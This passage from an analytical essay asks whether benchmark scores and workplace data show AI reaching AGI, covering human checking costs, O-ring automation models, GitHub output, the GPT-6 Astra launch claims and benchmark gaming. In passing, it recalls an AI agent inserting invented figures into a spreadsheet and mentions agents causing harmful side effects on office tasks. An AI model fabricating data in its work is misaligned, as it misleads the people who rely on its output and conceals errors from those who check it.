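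A person who checks the work changes the result much more. The table keeps the 85% success rate and the independent failures.

| How failures are handled | Jobs finished correctly | Human work per job |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 44% | None |
| A person checks each task, and the AI retries once after a failure | 89% | 5 to 10 checks |
| A person checks each task and repairs the failures, but misses one in five | 86% | 5 checks, 0.6 repairs |
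| A person checks each task and repairs every failure | 100% | 5 checks, 0.75 repairs |

If each task takes a person an hour and checking takes 27% of that time, as it did in GDPval, the last arrangement needs about 2.1 hours of human work instead of five. The system more than halves the labour but doesn't do the job by itself.

Checking takes less time when failures are rare and easy to see. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory trial in which a robot inserted and soldered cables for electric motors. The robot failed twice in 324 operations. A worker fixed each failure in about 47 seconds, and the two repairs added 0.5% to the production time.

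A person can also check only the final result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that hands AI several steps in a row, reviews the last output and starts again if it is wrong. The expected checking time is:

time for one check ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × …)

With five steps at 85% and a ten-minute check, this gives 10 ÷ 0.44 = 23 minutes. A person who checked each step, and had the AI repeat it until it was right, would need 59 minutes. Checking only at the end is therefore faster in this example unless the final check takes more than 26 minutes. It may well take longer when the errors are hard to find. A quick look at the final report would have missed the invented figures that the agent described earlier put in a spreadsheet.

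The model also shows why the share of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to how much of a job it will take over. In one example, AI does two steps of a workflow fairly well and two badly, so a task-share test would score it at 50% regardless of the order of the steps. If the two steps it does well are next to each other, the firm gives both to AI and checks once, and the total time falls from 28 to about 24 units. If a step it does badly separates them, each would need its own check, so the firm does everything by hand.

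The opposite can happen too. In another example, a firm gives AI a step even though AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time, because the neighbouring steps are expensive and AI does them reliably. Demirer, Horton and colleagues found some evidence for this pattern in Anthropic's usage data, where AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the steps around it. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it for that part of the analysis, but the result also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order.

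### Weak links and O-rings

Economists modeled work whose steps depend on each other long before language models. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one very bad step ruins the product however good the others are. Weak-link models similarly assume that plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another.

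Jones (2026) applies this to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that economic growth will accelerate only when AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. This differs from the charter's "most", because a system could do 60% of economically valuable work and leave the economy growing at nearly its old pace if people still limited how fast the other 40% gets done.

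Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the worker's productivity *a* multiplied by the time spent on it. If AI does *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, the output is:

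*θ*^*k* × (*a* × *h* ÷ (*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

The table assumes a worker has five hours for five tasks, with the quality of an hour's work set at 1. It shows how good AI must be at the next task before handing it over raises output.

| Tasks AI already does | Worker's time for each remaining task | Quality AI needs on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.25 hours | 0.53 |
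| 2 | 1.67 hours | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2.5 hours | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 hours | 5 |

AI can take over the first task even if it performs less than half as well as the worker did. By the fourth task, it has to do 25% better than the worker originally did, because the worker can now spend two and a half hours on that task. The remaining human tasks gain value as AI takes over the others because every improvement in them multiplies the value of all the rest.

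It also exposes a weakness in task-share tests. GDPval compares AI with a professional who did the task in the usual time, which corresponds to a quality of 1. If ties count as successes, an AI system that matched that quality on all five tasks would score 100%. But a firm that gave it the fourth task would get worse output than a firm that left the task to a person with time to spare.

The formula exaggerates this effect by assuming that quality rises in proportion to time. An email that takes five hours to write isn't five times as good as one that takes an hour. If quality grew only with the square root of the time, AI would need a quality of 1.12 for the fourth task and 2.24 for the fifth. The table also leaves out wages. Once AI does the fifth task, the firm no longer has to pay the worker, so it may accept much lower quality.

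For this reason Imas thinks firms have the strongest incentive to automate jobs that consist of only a few tasks. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains far more when that task is the last one a person does than when nineteen others remain. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, although consultants rank higher in exposure ratings.

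The number of people who keep their jobs depends on demand as well as productivity. If ten workers each become ten times as productive, nine will lose their jobs if customers buy no more than before, but the firm will need twenty workers if customers buy twenty times as much. Employment figures are therefore a poor test of how much work AI can do, whether they rise or fall.

### What a high score would mean

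In their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not imply end-to-end automation of digital professions. They expected people to delegate more of their work, as programmers already do with coding agents, and to spend a growing share of the working day planning and checking.

Brand and Burnham's main reason is that the testers chose self-contained tasks, in which the agent cannot ask questions or get feedback. The agent also works without the company policies, processes and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. They compare the three tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software fixes that covers only a small part of a programmer's job. They think showing more would require testing complete tasks in the messy context of real work.

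This argument is strongest for GDPval, whose tasks are parts of salaried jobs, and weaker for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers sell whole projects. An agent that passed every project there would have done most of what clients pay those freelancers for, apart from finding the clients and working out what they want. The best score on that index rose from about 4% when they wrote to 41.3% in November, but this doesn't affect their reasoning about salaried jobs, since the projects are as self-contained as before.

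Simulated workplaces add some of the missing complications of real work, and scores depend heavily on how many they add. The best score on APEX-Agents in February was 30%, but Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the shorter office tasks in *WorkBench Revisited*. If failures were independent, an agent doing thirty such tasks a day would complete all of them on only half of days, and about 44% of days would include a harmful side effect. Most of these failures would not spoil the other tasks, though, so one failed task would not usually waste the day's work.

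### From writing code to releasing software

Software is the best place to measure how task gains carry over to finished work, because programmers record each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared the two groups up to 30 weeks after adoption.

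| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

They estimate that these tools and autonomous agents together increase commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The 180% and 30% are not quite comparable, because they could not measure releases for the autonomous agents. Without those agents, commits increase by about 140%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

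Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort such as review. The values that best fit the autocomplete data imply that the two are poor substitutes for each other. Putting those values into their formula gives a rise in releases of about 9% from autocomplete's 228% increase in code, and of only 9.5% from an unlimited amount of code. They call the model highly stylised, and it holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Developers who save time on code could spend some of it on review, which would raise the 9.5% limit.

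Producing more software also doesn't mean that people use more of it. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to find them. The study covers public code and app stores, so it could miss gains in the software that companies write for their own use.

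The same arithmetic applies in factories. The cable-soldering robot raised the throughput of its stage by 81% to 99%, but that stage took about a tenth of the time needed to build a motor, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%. If the stage had taken no time, the gain would have been 11%.

Company surveys show a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*.

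That flat 37% is weak evidence that AI's effect has stalled. It counts companies with some effect, so it would not change if the effect doubled at each of them. Agents are also still rare within any one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of the survey's 1,719 respondents were scaling them in IT, where this was most common, and 3% in manufacturing. If agents cut a department's costs by a fifth, and that department accounted for 5% of a company's spending, total costs would fall by 1%, which a manager could easily attribute to something else.

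### Slow adoption or missing ability

Someone who thinks AI can already do most jobs could reasonably reply that the effects are slow because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. A firm that gives agents to programmers but keeps the same review meetings will produce more code but no more releases. The charter's definition concerns what systems can do, so slow effects of this kind wouldn't show that AI falls short of it.

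The model by Demirer, Horton and colleagues supports part of this reply. In the short run, a firm can only choose which steps of existing jobs to give to AI, while in the long run it can redraw the jobs themselves. Even in the short run, better AI may not change how the firm works until it passes a threshold. Suppose two neighbouring steps take a person 8 minutes each, and a single 6-minute check covers AI's work on both. If AI succeeds at each step 60% of the time, the firm does both by hand. At 62%, it gives both to AI. A test would show a gain of two points, but the firm would go from using no AI to using it for both steps.

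But people can use adoption lag to explain away any result unless somebody says in advance how long the lag should last. The two explanations lead to different predictions, which researchers could test in several ways.

Researchers could hold the AI model fixed and see whether gains still grow as people reorganise. Such growth would suggest that firms are the obstacle, while a jump when a new model arrives would suggest that ability is. The GitHub data fit the second explanation better. Among the earliest users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, the increase in commits did not grow after the initial spike. Among early users of Claude Code, the increase grew sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. However, this evidence is about individual developers and commits, and thirty weeks may be too short for a company to change how it reviews and releases software.

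New companies are another useful comparison because they have no old routines to change. Demirer, Horton and colleagues cite an experiment that gave start-ups the same AI tools and training but taught only some founders how to reorganise production around AI. If firms organised around agents from the start produce several times as much finished work per person as other firms, slow adoption explains much of the gap elsewhere. If review and customer contact limit them in the same way, the cause is probably the AI itself.

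The most direct test would give the remaining human tasks to AI. Researchers could let agents review and release software for some randomly chosen projects, with people doing it for the others, and compare the faults that users report. If the agents' releases were as good, this would suggest that people had been the bottleneck only because nobody had given agents the task. Researchers could test a whole job in a similar way. An agent could take over a bookkeeper's post for three months, with the bookkeeper's inbox, colleagues and authority to act, while an observer counts every time a person has to step in. For a fair test, the company should be free to redesign the job first, as long as it doesn't pass the difficult parts to somebody else.

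## Deciding whether a level has been reached

Until somebody runs a trial like the bookkeeper's, the only way to judge whether a model is AGI is to apply a rule to its published scores. The table applies seven such rules to two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 is the latest model with human-graded scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's president has suggested that people may remember GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI.

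| Rule | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties above 50% on GDPval | Passed (84.9%) | Not measurable | Ties count as successes; Astra has no GDPval score |
| The same, with the pass mark corrected for ties | Passed | Not measurable | GPT-5.5's lead is larger than the correction |
| Parity in occupations that earn most of GDPval's wages | Not measurable | Not measurable | Only five public tasks per occupation |
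| Half of Remote Labor Index projects accepted | Failed (6.25%) | Failed (20.8%) | A different kind of work |
| Above 50% on GDPval, at lower cost | Passed, by calculation | Not measurable | Checking costs less than redoing the work |
| Half of Remote Labor Index projects, at lower cost | Failed | Failed | Quality fails before cost matters |
| Most of the whole US wage bill | Not measurable | Not measurable | GDPval's occupations earn 29% of wages |

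### Where the verdicts change

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 did not separate wins from ties, but no plausible number of ties would change the conclusion. The model lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost unless more than 69.8% were ties. By comparison, 21% of GPT-5.2's comparisons were ties. A stricter reading of "outperform" requires clear wins in more than half of all comparisons, which GPT-5.5 also achieved if fewer than 34.9% were ties.

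Weighting by wages makes the result impossible to measure, though GPT-5.5 would probably pass. Its losses are equivalent to losing every comparison in 6.6 of the 44 occupations. It falls below 50% in an occupation only if it loses more than half of the comparisons there, so it can be below 50% in at most 13. The 13 occupations with the highest total pay account for just over half of the wages, so GPT-5.5 could fail, but only if it lost just over half of the comparisons in exactly those 13 and almost none in the other 31, which is very unlikely.

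Changing the kind of work tested affects the result most. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Remote Labor Index in November with 41.3%, but it would have needed 21 more accepted projects to reach 50%. The margin of error is about 6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

Including the model's cost makes little difference on GDPval. An expert who checked every GPT-5.5 draft would save money as long as the model cost less than about $220 per task. OpenAI has not published GPT-5.5's cost per task, but GPT-5.2 cost less than $4, so GPT-5.5 would have to cost more than 50 times as much for the expert to lose money.

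The result also depends on the pass mark. GPT-5.5 would fail the 90% rule that Morris and colleagues mention as an example, but with a pass mark of 50%, GPT-5.2 would have been AGI in December 2025. Under the 50% rule, six models from three companies in OpenAI's April 2026 table would count as AGI, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest of the six, at 67.3%. OpenAI did not call any of them AGI, so it evidently doesn't use this rule.

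### The claim of 3 September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing at the launch of GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Speaking for himself, he said "I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

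Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thinks it came in bits and pieces. He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies. A continuum is a reasonable way to describe gradual change. Fluent readers exist, even though nobody can name the day a child becomes one. But a teacher can still say what a child who isn't fluent gets wrong, whereas Brockman did not name any result that would have made him say that Astra falls short.

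The reports of the briefing contain three reasons for his view, and each is evidence of something other than a share of work.

- Astra can operate a computer as a person does. Brockman told reporters that progress had been held up by people writing connectors, the special links between a model and each program. If Astra no longer needs them, it can attempt work inside company software, which GDPval leaves out. But the launch tables compare Astra only with other models. Its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, doesn't show how it compares with an office worker.
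- AI models are solving mathematical problems that had been open for a century. This is evidence of very high ability in one field, while the charter asks about most work.
- People can use the models to speed up the economy and to help in their own lives. That is also true of spreadsheets.

The last two come from Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. The same article quotes Sam Altman, who had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days earlier.

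Press reports of the launch did not agree on OpenAI's definition either. Business Standard quoted the charter. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as or better than humans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave the definition as systems generally smarter than humans. Under Forlini's version, the system only has to match professionals, but it must be able to do every job, including roofing. Under the charter, it has to outperform humans, but it doesn't have to be able to do roofing. Constantin's version doesn't require any paid work, so Astra's mathematics would be better evidence of meeting it than a GDPval score.

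### What the launch tests measured

OpenAI's launch page for Astra has no GDPval score, and OpenAI did not explain why. One innocent explanation is that GPT-5.5 had already scored close to the highest level possible given how often human graders disagree, so the test could no longer distinguish between new models. The page instead highlighted ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

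*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports two scores for Astra. It scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize ran each scaffold at six levels of reasoning effort. Nine of the twelve runs scored above 50%, and six scored above 90%, all of them using OpenAI's features.

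The 99.9% is arguably the fairer measure of what the system can do, because a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol was tested with the standard scaffold. It also reports that a scaffold built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If clearing the games made a system AGI, Opus 5 would also qualify.

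ARC Prize also compared Astra with people. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that a full score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

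Knoop was applying ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can. The evidence that Astra meets the charter's definition is even weaker. The Remote Labor Index is the only human-graded test of paid work with a published result for Astra, and its evaluators accepted about a fifth of Astra's projects. On GDPval's tasks, AI judges at Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that implies Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Neither result proves Brockman wrong, since most kinds of work remain untested, but no measurement supports the claim that Astra outperforms people at most of them.

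### Which level of AGI the scores support

On the scale by Morris and colleagues, a system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and Expert if it reaches the 90th.

GDPval supports rating GPT-5.5 "Competent", but the rating should be limited to the "well-specified knowledge work" that OpenAI says the tests cover. The professionals in GDPval were experienced and carefully selected, so most were probably at or above the median of their occupation. A model that ties with or beats one of them on a task is probably at the 50th percentile or higher on that task. GPT-5.5 tied or won in 84.9% of comparisons.

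The same score isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5.5 is an Expert. If the professionals were a random sample of their occupations, 84.9% would put the model near the 85th percentile on average, just below the required 90th. If they were all from the top tenth, the model would be well above the 90th. A tester needs at least ten professionals per task to identify the 90th percentile. Having them do the 220 public tasks would cost about $876,000, before grading. The 99th percentile, which Morris and colleagues consider the equivalent of the AGI definition in OpenAI's charter, would need at least 100 professionals per task and cost about $8.8 million.

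ARC-AGI-3 fills one gap in the evidence because it tests whether a system can learn something new. Astra beat the median player on nearly every game level. That median covers only people who finished the level, so it is slightly harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried. But the players were ordinary members of the public, and the skill tested was playing puzzle games. Also, the GDPval score belongs to GPT-5.5 and the ARC-AGI-3 score to Astra, while an AGI level has to be reached by a single system.

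No system has matched the professional on even half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The evidence therefore supports a claim of 50th-percentile performance on well-specified office tasks, but does not yet support any level above Emerging across most non-physical work.

### A rule that counts profit

Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed on a test for AGI based on profit instead of tasks. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. The companies needed a test because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI reached AGI.

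A profit rule has some advantages over a task-share test. Nobody can raise profits by training on the test questions, accountants can check the figure, and the cost of running the system is subtracted from it. Profit also counts only work that customers are willing to pay for.

Profit is a poor measure of how much work a system does. The $100 billion is less than 1% of what US employers pay in wages in a year, so a company could earn it from one popular product that does a narrow job. A system that did half of all office work might earn almost nothing if three competitors sold equally good systems at cost. Judging whether a system is "capable of generating" the profit also requires a forecast about prices, competitors and customers, which is harder to check than profits already earned.

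The rule no longer seems to have any effect. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but they did not publish the panel's criteria. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch were a personal opinion, not a declaration of the kind the panel would verify.

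### How a rule decays

A test score is useful only if it predicts how well a system does on work outside the test. Suppose models that score 80% on a test have usually been able to do about 80% of similar work elsewhere, so a tester makes 80% the pass mark. A developer whose model scores 65% then hires experts to write thousands of training exercises in the style of the test. The model's score rises to 85% and it passes, but its success on other work rises only from 65% to 70%, below the roughly 80% that a pass used to predict.

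Training on the kind of work in a test is legitimate in itself. A model that learns to lay out spreadsheets properly for GDPval will also lay them out properly for customers. The training is a problem when the gains don't carry over to real work, and you can't tell from the score alone whether they do.

OpenAI's launch results include an example of how large the gap can be. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models may have seen old flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026, after the cutoff for Astra's training data.

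| Model | ExploitBench | Version with new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Astra is ahead on both versions, but with a pass mark of 50%, it passes one and fails the other.

Progress can also quickly make a test too easy. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Less than six months later, one model scored nearly 100% with a custom adapter. ARC Prize considers this real progress and is now working out what the next test should measure.

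A developer can also raise a score without further training by choosing among results. OpenAI's launch page gives each model's highest score at any effort level. If six settings were equally good and each score varied by about 3 points from run to run, the best of the six would be about 4 points too high on average. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures after publishing the page, some of them for competitors' models. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI is less critical. He says that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and its setup are still changing, and he wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a figure.

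### What slows the decay

Keeping tasks private prevents developers from training on them directly, as long as someone else holds the tasks. OpenAI has not published 1,100 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, but it also trains models that are tested on them. There is no evidence that it has trained on these tasks, but outsiders cannot check. The Remote Labor Index is better protected because the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI hold its private projects. Even then, testing a model through its developer's servers sends the developer the tasks.

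Private tasks do not always reveal that a model has gained from public ones. In September, Artificial Analysis updated its general index of model ability, adding an office automation test with private tasks and a newer version of a coding test. Astra had been about five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the index, but drew level on the new one. If Astra's score had depended more than its rival's on having seen public tests, the gap would probably have widened.

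Testers should also fix the full rule, not just the pass mark, before they see the results. AutomationBench, Zapier's test of office workflows, has two versions. Astra scored 41.4% on Zapier's version and 69% on the one by Artificial Analysis, so whether it met a rule requiring "half of AutomationBench" would depend on the version. A usable rule would specify the version, the scaffold, the effort setting, the number of runs, who grades the work and how ties count.

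ARC Prize did part of this by stating in advance that a full score would not prove AGI, so it did not have to invent an objection in September. But it did not state what *would* prove AGI, which meant its test could never have confirmed a claim like Brockman's. If a rule fixed in advance turns out to be bad, the tester can write a better one for the next model, but should still publish the current model's verdict under the old rule.

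Fresh samples are the best protection, because nobody can train on tasks that don't exist yet. At the Remote Labor Index's average price of $41 per project, another 550 freelance projects would cost only about $22,500, though cleaning them and grading the results would cost far more.

A fresh sample of tasks can be harder or easier than the old one, so a lower score does not prove that developers trained towards the old tasks. A tester can check by including a model that is older than the original test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 the month before OpenAI published GDPval, so the public tasks cannot have been in its training data. If Opus 4.1 scored about the same on new GDPval tasks as on the old ones while the newest models dropped by 15 points, the likely cause would be training towards the test. If all the models, including Opus 4.1, dropped by 15 points, the new tasks would be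 harder, and the tester would have to lower the pass mark.
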